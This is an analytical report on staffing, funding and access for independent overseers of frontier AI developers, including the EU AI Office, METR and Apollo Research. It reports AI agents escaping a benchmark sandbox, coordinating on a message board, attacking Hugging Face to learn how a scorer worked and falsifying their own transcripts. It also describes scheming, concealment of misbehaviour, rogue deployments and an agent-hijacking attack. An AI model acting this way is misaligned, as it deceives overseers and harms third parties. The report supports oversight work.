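# Funding and staffing independent oversight of frontier AI developers

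## Who oversees frontier AI developers, and what "enough resources" means

Frontier AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. An oversight body is an organization outside the developer that tests its models or examines its safety work. Governments run some of these bodies; others are nonprofits or commercial firms. Much of their early work was testing models shortly before release. During 2026, developers and governments gave them more to check, including company risk reports, internal monitoring systems, incidents and training runs. They may not have the people, money and tools to check all of it.

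In October 2026, Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees the month before, according to its investor prospectus, as cited in Weinberg's *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires*. That is one METR assessor for roughly every 880 employees. Whether six is too few depends on what they have to do.

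### Four kinds of overseer

| Kind | Examples | Source of the mandate | Who pays | Can it compel access? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator with legal powers | EU AI Office | The EU AI Act | The public, through the EU budget | Yes, with fines behind the request |
| Government testing institute | UK AI Security Institute; US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Government decision, plus voluntary agreements with developers | The public, through the national budget | No |
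| Nonprofit or commercial evaluator | METR, Apollo Research, SecureBio | An agreement with the developer | Donors, or fees from clients | No; it sees what the agreement grants |
| Auditor required by law | A firm that a developer engages under a US state law | A statute that binds the developer | Normally the developer | Indirectly, through the developer's own legal duty |

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is the sole authority supervising providers of general-purpose AI models across the EU, according to the OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026). It can request evaluations of a model, issue warnings and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of global annual turnover.

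The government institutes rely on developers' consent. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) calls the company's agreements with both institutes voluntary. *A deal not worth making*, an October 2025 opinion piece in Transformer by the journalist Shakeel Hashim, included "formal authorization" of CAISI among the things federal legislation should provide, which implies that no statute had established it by then.

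The leverage of an auditor required by law is less direct. The statute requires the developer to find an auditor and open its records, and an auditor who is denied access can refuse to sign the audit report. Who picks and pays the auditor depends on the statute. In financial auditing, the obvious model, the audited company pays.

These categories share staff. METR gets a small part of its income from a technical assistance contract with the EU AI Office, under which it helps assess the risk that humans lose control of AI systems. METR's *Featured Research* also mentions a partnership with the UK institute. An estimate of the world's oversight capacity could therefore count the same specialist twice, once as a private evaluator and once as part of the regulator's expertise.

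### Mandate, capacity and load ratio

A body's mandate is the set of tasks that it must or may carry out, fixed by law, government decision or contract. Its capacity is what it can put to those tasks: staff hours, skills, computing power and money. The load ratio compares the two in hours:

load ratio = hours of work the mandate requires in a year ÷ staff hours available in that year

A hypothetical oversight body with ten full-time staff, each with 1,600 hours a year left after holidays, training and administration, has 16,000 hours a year for its duties. If those duties need 20,000 hours, the load ratio is 1.25 and the backlog grows by 4,000 hours a year. After four years, clearing the backlog would take the whole staff a full year, even if no new work came in.

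Staff time is usually measured in full-time equivalents (FTE), where one FTE is one person working full time for a year. This can differ a good deal from a headcount. Apollo Research, an evaluator that looks for deceptive behaviour in AI models, is putting six people into OpenAI for four months, according to the newsletter writer Zvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. If they all work full time, that comes to two FTE, whereas six METR staff working full time at Anthropic for a year would supply six.

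When the ratio of work to capacity rises above 1, a regulator that must answer every notification builds up a visible queue. An evaluator that can choose its projects has no queue, because it drops the work it cannot reach, and outsiders see only the reports it publishes. The lack of a backlog is therefore weak evidence that a voluntary body has enough staff.

The ratio also counts all hours as interchangeable, although reviewers have different expertise. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, while METR has reviewed the sections on misalignment and automated research. A biologist's spare week does little to help with an overdue test of monitoring software. A body with an overall ratio of 0.8 can therefore still have a specialist with a two-year backlog.

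An overseer therefore has "enough resources" when its load ratio is no higher than 1 in each skill its current mandate calls for, and its staff have the computing power and tools to use their hours. Because adequacy is relative to the mandate, a government or developer can lower the ratio by hiring or by giving the overseer less to do, but giving it less to do leaves the public no better protected.

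### Power, access, independence and resources

Legal power is the ability to force a developer to cooperate. Access is what the overseer gets to see and whom it gets to question. Independence is the overseer's freedom to choose its methods and publish unwelcome conclusions. Resources are the capacity just described. Even overseers can treat access as a resource. The AI Security Institute lists its annual funding, its priority access to government computing power and its early access to companies' models under a single heading about resources. The funding and computing access belong to the institute, but its early access to models depends on the companies' continued goodwill.

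The UK institute is the clearest case of a body that lacks only legal power. It tests leading models before release, has more than 100 technical staff, and gets its £66 million a year from the government rather than from the companies whose models it tests. Voluntary testing can still find serious problems. OpenAI reports that CAISI staff, working under a similar voluntary arrangement, found two unknown vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on its user's behalf. They combined these with a technique for hijacking the agent to build an attack that succeeded about half the time. But OpenAI had good reason to want that flaw found, and legal power matters when a developer doesn't want its models examined.

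Poor access is the main complaint about OpenAI's programme. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November 2026 the company signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and promised them "deep access" to internal models and systems. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had spoken in September of "employee-like access". In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors have very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo confirms part of this. It says that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts its team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.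 OpenAI answers that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this work, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

Extra staff would not help Apollo or METR read messages they cannot open. These groups also lack legal power, so the example is not purely about access. A regulator could still have the same problem if its statute covered documents but not conversations with staff.

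An auditor required by law can have legal power, access to the developer's records and fees that cover its hours, and still lack independence. If the developer chooses the auditor, the auditor's fees next year depend on the company it is auditing now. Voluntary evaluators face a similar problem. CNA reports experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI pick their own reviewers, and SecureBio, on the lowest of Anthropic's planned access tiers, needs the company's approval to publish.

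An evaluator chosen by a developer can still criticize it. In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research. The reviewers found that a staff survey Anthropic relied on gave little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic let METR into its offices five months later. METR's funding probably makes such reviews easier to write, because it has taken no money from AI companies and cannot accept donations made by their employees or at their direction. It does receive large amounts of free model use from them. This review is decent evidence about METR, but rather poor evidence about how critical other evaluators chosen by developers would be.

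The remaining requirement is resources, and METR's team at Anthropic is a natural example. The team has broad access, and the company cannot veto its findings, though it relies on an agreement, which is an imperfect substitute for legal power. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the team is far too small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He notes that Anthropic itself compares the arrangement to bank examination, and that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners with rotating staff. He expects the six to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, so that "something goes unreviewed". Krell is commenting from outside and doesn't estimate the hours involved, but his reasoning about volume is sound, because employee-level access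 gives six people a whole company's documents to read.

Funding may not be what limits the team to six people. METR's *Updates* records commitments of around $71 million raised in the six months to August 2026. Even with that much money, an overseer still has to hire people with the right skills and get a developer's permission to enter its building.

### What to measure a budget against

A budget figure alone is of little use for judging whether an overseer has enough resources, because that depends on the work it must do. The UK institute's £66 million would be more than enough to test two models a year, but far too little to supervise every training run in the industry. The best comparison would be with the hours of work the mandate requires, but few bodies publish them. Outsiders can instead use the number of developers, model releases or incidents, or the industry's spending. The sensible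 choice is the measure that triggers the overseer's duty, which is developers for a regulator that supervises companies, releases for a testing institute, and incidents for an investigator. Spending is most useful for tracking whether an overseer is keeping pace with the industry over time.

Counting developers is the simplest measure because there are so few. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a single risk assessment that covered the most capable internal models at four of them: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. If each needed a resident team as large as METR's at Anthropic, the total would be 24 people. But this measure doesn't account for a company's growth. Anthropic's staff grew more than fivefold in under two years, from 940 at the end of 2024, without changing the number of developers.

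Even the staff figure understates the growth in activity. By August 2026, AI agents directed by Anthropic's employees were working about six times as many hours as the employees themselves, and 19 times as many in its research organizations, according to company data in Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. Not all of those hours produce something an assessor must read, and METR can use agents too, but comparing six people with 5,300 leaves out most of the hours worked at the company.

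Releases are becoming a worse measure of oversight work, though they look like a better fit because for years a release was what prompted a test. METR lists nine evaluations of named models or groups of models dated 2025 and only two dated 2026 (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September). Counting evaluations per release would miss METR's shift to other work. Its reviews of companies' risk reports and methods, tests of their monitoring systems, incident investigations and cross-company assessments rose from two in 2025 to eight by early November 2026, including later entries that METR has posted.

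The release count also omits models that a company uses internally before selling them, or without ever selling them. METR's four-company assessment examined such models and concluded that agents in internal use plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge.

The number of incidents is a closer measure of the harm that oversight is supposed to prevent. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has sued OpenAI, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reports. They include the summer 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Dividing an investigator's staff by 80 would be a weak test of whether it has enough people. The figure is a plaintiff's allegation, and it gives the Hugging Face breach, which led to an outside investigation by METR, the same weight as the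 smallest event on the list. Incidents also arrive in clusters, so a team that could handle a year's average may be overwhelmed in a single month. The count also depends on detection, and METR warned in October 2026 that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour. Recorded incidents could therefore fall because models are safer or because fewer incidents are detected.

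Comparisons with industry spending are the most dramatic and need the most care. TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* reports from the company's filing that Anthropic's personnel costs were $1.711 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $489 million a year earlier. At that rate, METR's $71 million would pay Anthropic's staff for less than four days. But about $1.1 billion of the quarter's cost was stock, and if that is excluded, the same money would last about eleven days, nearly three times as long.

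Computing costs further distort the comparison between a developer's spending and an overseer's budget. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts Anthropic's long-term purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, most of it for computing. An overseer does not have twice as much to read when a developer rents twice as many chips, although testing the resulting models may well cost more. Personnel spending is more informative because it indicates the pay an oversight body must compete with to hire the same researchers.

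## How duties turn into hours of work

To work out how many people its duties require, an overseer multiplies the number of cases of each kind by the hours one case takes, adds up the results, and divides by the hours an employee can spend on casework in a year:

required FTE = sum over all tasks of (cases per year × hours per case) ÷ productive hours per FTE

Suppose a regulator supervises ten developers, each of which releases four models a year. Each year, it tests every release, reviews each developer's safety framework (the company's written policy for managing severe risks) once, and investigates 30 incidents. All the inputs in this example are invented.

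| Task | Cases per year | Hours per case | Hours per year | Hours if releases and incidents double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a release | 40 | 600 | 24,000 | 48,000 |
| Reviewing a safety framework | 10 | 800 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Inquiring into an incident | 30 | 300 | 9,000 | 18,000 |
| Total | | | 41,000 | 74,000 |

At 1,400 productive hours per employee, the regulator needs about 29 FTE at first and about 53 after the doubling. If it has 40 staff, it has 56,000 hours a year, so its load ratio rises from 0.73 to 1.32 and it falls 18,000 hours behind each year. There are still ten developers, so anyone who judged the regulator's size by the number of companies it supervises would see no reason to hire.

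The 1,400 hours are fewer than the 1,600 in the previous section's example because they also exclude time spent building new tests, which doesn't belong to any one case. At 1,600 hours, the regulator would need about 26 people before the doubling and 46 after it. An error in the hours figure would therefore change the number of staff needed, but by less than a surge in cases would.

### Why delays come before the backlog

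At a load ratio of 0.73, the regulator has 15,000 spare hours a year. It needs some slack because cases arrive unevenly, and staff can't save the hours of a quiet week for a busy one. If ten extra incidents arrive at once and bring 3,000 hours of work, the staff can clear them in about ten weeks. At a load ratio of 0.95, they have only 2,800 spare hours a year, so the same work takes more than a year.

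Queueing theory gives the general pattern. In its simplest model, one team handles one case at a time, cases arrive at random, and their lengths vary widely. The average wait before work starts is then

average wait = load ratio ÷ (1 − load ratio) × average length of a case

If a case takes a month, the average wait is one month at a ratio of 0.5, a little under three months at 0.73, nine months at 0.9 and 19 months at 0.95. The wait grows without limit as the share of time left for catching up approaches zero. Waits would be much shorter with a staff of 40 who can take over each other's cases, but not with a pair of biologists who handle every biological-weapons test.

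Delay can defeat the purpose of testing a model before its release. Outside reviewers have had anything from less than a week to more than 20 working days with a model before it went on sale. A team that starts three weeks late may miss the release, or finish on time by cutting the test short. Cutting the test short lowers the hours per case and makes the load ratio look healthy, so an overseer's past timesheets are a poor guide to the hours its duties need.

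*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), a study of auditing in nine high-risk settings, suggests handling surges in work by keeping some staff time free or maintaining a pool of accredited outside experts. It adds that signing framework agreements in advance could speed up the experts' appointment. Spare staff time is hard to defend in a budget hearing because it looks wasteful until a surge comes.

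### What counts as a release, and how long a test takes

Overseers have some choice in how many releases they count. In the estimates Stein and colleagues collected, a case is one new model or a significant update, such as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Version numbers like GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5.5 suggest that developers now also release smaller updates, and a regulator has to decide which of these to test fully.

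The UK government's institute, UK AISI, suggests testing a model when it passes the previous best on general benchmarks, whether during training or in use. It also suggests testing after a developer makes a major change to a product already on sale, such as connecting it to web search or letting customers fine-tune it. Its suggested triggers also include outside developments, because other people's research can help users get more out of an existing model. The caseload can therefore rise in a month when no developer releases anything.

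The hours per test depend mainly on the kind of test. Experts consulted by Stein and colleagues estimated that an automated benchmark run, in which a model answers a fixed set of questions, takes one to three people a week. In other tests, specialists or purpose-built software try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model. The experts expected that within one to three years, each of these tests would take 10 to 100 people a month if the risks proved serious. The invented 600 hours per release equal about five people working for a month, which is enough for a good deal of benchmarking but only half of the smallest test of the second kind.

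Tests take longer as models become able to work on longer tasks. An evaluator can check the answer to an exam question in a minute, but an agent that works alone for days may leave a record of millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), and someone has to find the few lines that matter. If a setup error spoils the run, the evaluator has to pay for those days of computing again.

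### Training and internal use

Testing the finished model also misses much of what overseers now want to examine. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model in internal use might tamper with its successor long before the successor reaches customers. Some risks also depend on company procedures, such as whether monitoring covers every deployment, and evaluators learn little about those by testing the model alone.

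The case for examining training is less settled. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) concerns scheming, in which an AI covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. A finished model escapes detection only if it chooses carefully when to act on those goals and its reasoning is too opaque for outsiders to interpret. Evaluators might catch such a model earlier, during training, while its reasoning is still legible. Apollo Research thinks this is likely but is "very uncertain", and it concedes that nobody has yet seen a scheming model emerge outside experiments. It also plans to carry out these assessments itself, so it has an interest in the answer. The uncertainty is a reason to start with small pilots, but an overseer whose mandate covers training needs staff hours for it either way.

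The proposed assessments differ a good deal in the work they involve:

- In a checkpoint evaluation, the evaluator tests saved copies of the model from different points in training. The developer can run a fixed set of tests and send back the results, which saves the evaluator time. Letting the evaluator follow up on what it finds takes longer but reveals more.
- A data inspection covers the training examples, the practice environments and the model's attempts at the tasks in them. To make sense of the attempts, the inspector needs to know details of the developer's training algorithm.
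- For a process review, the developer keeps a log of its decisions during training. A reviewer might learn, say, that staff saw alarming reasoning and responded by adding examples of nicer-looking reasoning, which could hide the problem without curing it.

Apollo Research expects benchmark testing and training data review to require different skills and perhaps different organizations, so an overseer can't simply move its benchmark testers to training data. Assessors can review the data while training is still under way, without holding up a release. This makes their deadlines easier to meet but doesn't reduce the hours of work required.

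Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much work an embedded evaluation takes. The team going into OpenAI will study whether training rewards models for subverting the company's controls, whether tests can provoke such subversion, whether it happens in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. If everyone works full time, the team amounts to about two FTE, which is 2,800 hours at the rate used above, or 700 hours per question. One such project a year at each of ten developers would add 28,000 hours to the invented regulator's 41,000. This would raise the load ratio of its 40 staff from 0.73 to 1.23, even with no additional releases or incidents. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such work "may not amount to much" if the evaluators have too few resources.

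### Incidents, and the Hugging Face inquiry

Incident numbers are even less certain than release numbers. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 cases in which AI agents built by large developers did things their users had not wanted, escaped from a test environment or made up results. California alleges 80 at OpenAI alone, so the two probably use different thresholds. At 300 hours each, 44 inquiries would take 13,200 hours and 80 would take 24,000, a difference of nearly eight full-time staff.

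The hours per incident are easier to study because METR has published a detailed account of one inquiry. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks AI agents to exploit known flaws in software. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but many found a shared software store and used it as a message board. About 1,200 agents posted over 70,000 messages and files there within a week, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked. Two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

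Three people working eight hours a day for six days would total 144 hours. But the inquiry ran for four weeks, from the agreement on July 29 to publication on August 26, during which the team sent OpenAI six drafts and dealt with four rounds of feedback and redactions. If all three had worked 40-hour weeks throughout, the total would be 480 hours. The 300 hours in the invented example therefore look about right, even for an unusually large incident.

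That figure understates what a regulator would need, because it leaves out help the team had. The team worked from about 1,300 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning, and many ran to several million tokens. Even at one million tokens each, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours to read them all, which is more than the whole 40-person regulator has in a year. The team gave most of the reading to AI agents, but found their work often unreliable and hard to check. OpenAI supplied about $400,000 of free model use for this and raised the team's usage limit tenfold. Nine OpenAI researchers also answered questions in some depth. Thirty inquiries a year on that scale would cost about $12 million in computing, which the staffing formula doesn't include.

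The work also took longer than planned. OpenAI and METR had planned a single two-day visit, but the team went back twice because the first sets of data were incomplete. On the third visit, which a two-day limit would have ruled out, the team learned that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, making it look as though they had run one command when they had run another. It found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts.

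Six days of investigation still left much unexamined. The terms excluded earlier message boards that agents had used in training since May, and the break-in to OpenAI's systems that continued after July 13. They also excluded questions about how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and whether its planned fixes were adequate. The investigators couldn't run the model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident.

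Some of the gaps came from lack of time. The team ran twelve automated searches for particular kinds of behaviour but could not read much of the analysis from three of them, including one on how agents evaded security checks. It also discovered late that an agent had abandoned its task to try to extract information from the scorer, and never found out whether the attempt worked.

The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. That access would fill some of the largest gaps but also make each inquiry longer. For an incident of this size, 300 hours is better read as the time needed for a partial answer.

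### Published estimates of the staff required

Stein and colleagues tried to estimate how many people a public body would need to audit advanced AI in an economy the size of the United States. They counted the staff who do audit work at US regulators in other industries, divided each count by that industry's revenue, and scaled the result to the US advanced AI industry, which was estimated at $25 billion at the time.

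| Industry | Audit staff at the public body (FTE) | Scaled to a $25 billion industry |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aviation | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Cybersecurity of the power grid | Under 30 | 250–400 |
| Medical devices | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Credit ratings, radio devices, company accounts | 30 or fewer | Under 30 |

They conclude that if AI remains risky and a few firms dominate it, a public body in a jurisdiction like the US will need hundreds of audit staff. The scaled figures range from fewer than 30 people to 2,000, so the estimate depends almost entirely on which industry AI resembles. They think AI is closest to nuclear power and aviation, where risks to outsiders are high and information is sensitive. The lowest figures in the table are low partly because they don't count work done by private firms. For example, private auditors check company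 accounts, and by this count only two people at the US securities regulator work on supervising the system.

The authors call the calculation "a first, simplistic estimate". For aviation, they assumed that the regulator divides its staff equally among its listed responsibilities. The nuclear figure is scaled up from a few dozen people in a market worth well under $1 billion, so a small error in the size of that market changes the estimate by hundreds of people. Revenue is also a questionable measure of how many auditors are needed. If AI revenue rose from $25 billion to $100 billion, the estimated number of auditors would quadruple, even if the same companies had released the same number of models. The authors acknowledge in a footnote that industry size "does not necessarily correlate" with the demand for audits.

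Their second method is closer to the staffing formula. Eleven experts estimated how many people and weeks each task in auditing one model would take. Four of the tasks could each require 10 to 100 people for a month: red-teaming by specialists, drawing out dangerous capabilities and tendencies, studying how people interact with the model, and assessing its effects on society. Judging the evidence would take another 3 to 20 people for a month, and project management 2 to 5.

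These estimates total 45 to 425 person-months per model, or roughly 4 to 35 FTE. The 40 releases in the invented example would therefore need 150 to about 1,400 people. Adding up the extremes exaggerates the range, since the tasks are unlikely to all need the least work or all need the most. The estimates also assume serious risks, and six of the eleven experts worked on AI audits at regulators or nonprofits, where people may be inclined to think audits need more staff. Still, even the low end is nearly nine times the 600 hours assumed above. I would put more weight on that comparison than on the revenue figures, because it is based on the work oversight requires.

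These totals cover everyone who takes part in an audit, and a public body would not have to employ them all. Stein and colleagues propose that the public body run the tests that require deep access to a model, while private firms under its supervision handle governance reviews, security audits and simple benchmarks. The think tank Pour Demain has made a separate estimate for the EU AI Office.

### Whether choosing cases breaks the link

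This arithmetic assumes that overseers examine every case in full. If they instead took a sample or picked the riskiest cases, a larger industry might not need many more staff. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, considers outside assessment particularly valuable for models near or past dangerous levels of capability, and for new kinds of safeguard. METR wants companies to track all incidents but investigate only the worst in depth.

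Screening can greatly reduce the staff needed. Suppose the hypothetical regulator spends 60 hours screening each of its 40 releases and gives ten of them the full 600-hour test. It also spends ten hours logging each incident and fully investigates ten of them. Together with the framework reviews, this work takes 19,700 hours, or 14 FTE instead of 29. If releases and incidents double but the number of full tests and investigations stays the same, the regulator needs only two more FTE, for a total of 16.

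Random sampling works well for questions about what is common. To check whether its transcripts were complete, METR drew 100 messages at random from the message board and looked for the agents that had written them. In 99 cases, it found the likely author or the author of the script that had posted the message. A sample of 100 would have been nearly as informative for a board of seven million messages, because the precision of the estimate depends on the number of messages sampled and hardly at all on the number on the board.

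Sampling works badly for rare events, which are often what safety overseers care about. Among the roughly 1,300 transcripts, METR found only three to six examples of agents considering whether to alert a human. If each was in a different transcript, a random sample of 100 transcripts would have had a 21% to 38% chance of including at least one. Sampling developers also works badly, because there are so few that leaving out half of them saves little work, and the one that causes a disaster may be in the half nobody examined.

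Picking the riskiest cases should solve this if the overseer knows how to recognize them. In the Hugging Face inquiry, OpenAI chose the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion, which seems a sensible way to find an attack. METR checked them against a random sample of messages and found that they covered only a minority of the attack. OpenAI's larger check put the share at roughly 30%. METR's random sample took little work, so an overseer that selects cases by risk should keep some hours for random checks of the cases it passed over.

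The number of high-risk cases may also grow, which is a harder problem. A new frontier model often beats the previous best, and as models improve, more of them will pass any given threshold for dangerous capability. If 40 of the regulator's 80 releases need the full test instead of ten, its workload rises to 40,400 hours, and it again needs 29 people, as many as when it tested everything.

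## The EU AI Office

The EU AI Office can choose most of its cases, so its workload depends largely on how much it decides to examine. The EU's AI Act has applied to providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, but the office could only engage with them informally until August 2, 2026, when it gained the power to compel them.

### What it may do and what it must do

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers that build on one another. The office can demand documents and information. If the answers are inadequate, or its scientific panel of outside experts warns of a systemic risk, the office can conduct its own evaluation of the model. It can also order the provider to comply with the Act, reduce a risk or, at worst, withdraw the model from the EU market. The office can enforce all three powers with fines.

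The office also receives work it does not choose. Nemko's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* notes that providers of models that pose systemic risk must report serious incidents. Companies that build products on a model have a legal right to complain about its provider.

| Task | Article of the AI Act | What prompts it | Can the office decline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request documents and information | 91 | The office's own decision | Yes |
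| Evaluate a model | 92 | Inadequate information, or a warning from the scientific panel | Yes |
| Order changes, or restrict or withdraw a model | 93 | A breach or a serious systemic risk | Yes |
| Impose a fine | 101 | A deliberate or negligent breach | Yes |
| Receive reports of serious incidents | 55 | An incident involving a model with systemic risk | No |
| Receive complaints from companies that build on a model | 89 | A complaint | No |

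Christoph puts the maximum fine for withholding information at 1% of worldwide turnover, while the legal publisher Mondaq, citing Article 101, puts it at 3%, the same as for other breaches. Mondaq's figure matches the wording of the article. If the maximum for withholding information were lower, a company that expected a 3% fine for another breach could save money by hiding the evidence.

On paper, the office can demand more access than any voluntary evaluator has. Under the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), this access can include a model's source code, its weights (the numbers that training produces) and the computers that host it. It can match or exceed the access of the company's own employees. The office can also make the company switch off logs that would record what the evaluators did. To use this access, the office needs engineers who can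 work directly with a frontier model's code and weights.

The AI Office also needs lawyers. Before the Commission fines a provider, it must send the provider preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The provider's outside lawyers and technical experts can then ask to see the file, and the Commission has to settle disputes over which documents are confidential. The Commission can impose interim measures in an emergency without first opening proceedings, but an ordinary case will occupy staff for months after the technical work is done.

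It is hard to predict how much work the office will have to do. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) announced separate reporting channels for the public, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models, and any of these could bring in cases. According to Christoph, developers that refuse to sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, as Meta has, can expect more requests for information than those that sign, which would add to the office's work.

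### What the Digital Omnibus added

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act, gave the office a second job. The original Act left most supervision of AI systems (products, rather than the models inside them) to national authorities. Many of those authorities were slow to start. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, reports that only eight of the 27 member states were on the Commission's list of national contact points by March 2026, seven months after the deadline.

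The office now supervises AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying model. It also supervises AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine. The office supervises ChatGPT because OpenAI makes both the product and the model, whereas a national authority normally supervises a shop's chatbot that runs on an OpenAI model. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions, including systems for law enforcement, border management and the courts.

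For these products, the office can inspect a provider's premises and interview people there. Mondaq describes those powers only for AI systems. For models, it describes evaluations and requests for information. The office may therefore have a right to a model's weights when investigating how a company trained it, but no equally clear right to question the people who did the training.

The office is taking on the extra work in stages. It began enforcing transparency rules and bans on certain harmful practices in August 2026, and a ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual imagery follows on December 2. The rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. After that, providers under the office's sole supervision must report serious incidents in high-risk systems directly to it, according to Abreu Advogados'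 *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*. The office can plan for these dates, but it can't plan for a surge in incidents at AI developers in the same way.

The best available guide to the size of this second job is a hiring plan. In November 2025, when the Commission was about to propose the Omnibus, *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the office wanted 53 more people to centralize enforcement and run a regulatory sandbox, in which companies try out products under a regulator's supervision. At 1,400 productive hours each, they would supply about 74,000 hours a year.

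### How many people do the work

Published figures for the office's size run from 36 people to more than 140 because they count different groups.

The largest figure comes from Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology. In a 2026 reply to a member of the European Parliament, before the new powers took effect, she said the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office work on*, quotes her as saying that most of the unit's members have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. An undated Commission web page gives a total of more than 125, which is probably an older count.

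*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit had 36 staff in late July. This is probably the same safety unit, and vacancies or a different way of counting could explain the gap. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* also covers a second unit, which handles regulation and compliance, and reports that the two had 71 people in total just before enforcement began. That leaves 30 to 35 people in the compliance unit.

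The most useful of these numbers for judging enforcement is 71, about half the office. The rest of the office has other work, including standards, guidance and representing the Commission in international forums such as the G7 and the OECD. Working with advisory bodies also takes time. In November 2026, the office briefed one of them on its enforcement work, a proposed law on children and a cybersecurity plan, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It had also drafted a template for organizations that must assess how high-risk AI affects fundamental rights.

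The office is getting more staff, but later than some reports suggest. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported in July that the office was expanding by 38 people who would monitor AI companies. Politis reports about 40 contract posts across the two units and says the Commission expects them to become available during 2027. These are almost certainly the same posts. If so, the office will be without them for at least its first five months of enforcement.

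Filling all 38 posts would bring the two units to about 110 people, an increase of more than half, but much of that increase may go to work under the Omnibus. If the 38 posts are what came of the plan for 53, the office will have 38 people for work it thought needed 53, a load ratio of about 1.4 for that part of its mandate. The other 15 might come from elsewhere in the Commission. If they don't, Omnibus work will take staff time away from supervising frontier models, even after the expansion.

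The office's funding is harder to trace than its staffing. In 2025, Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* used figures from the Center for Future Generations to compare the office's €46.5 million with the £100 million the UK institute started with. The comparison is loose, since the UK money was to set up a body that tests models, while the EU office does many other things. Neither AP nor Politis reports what the new posts will cost or which budget line will pay for them. The office's money comes from the EU budget rather than from a charge on AI developers like the supervision fee that very large platforms pay under another EU law.

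### The first requests for information

The office used its new powers within a month, sending two sets of formal requests in late August 2026 (accounts differ on whether it was the 24th or the 29th). The larger set, on copyright and transparency, went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks about compliance. The other set covered security, outside evaluation of models, and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name the recipients of this set, but Mondaq reports that Virkkunen confirmed they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

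The figure of 30 therefore overstates how much safety work the office had begun. Checking one developer's account of its internal security takes much more time than asking 30 companies for the same missing document, and it requires different skills.

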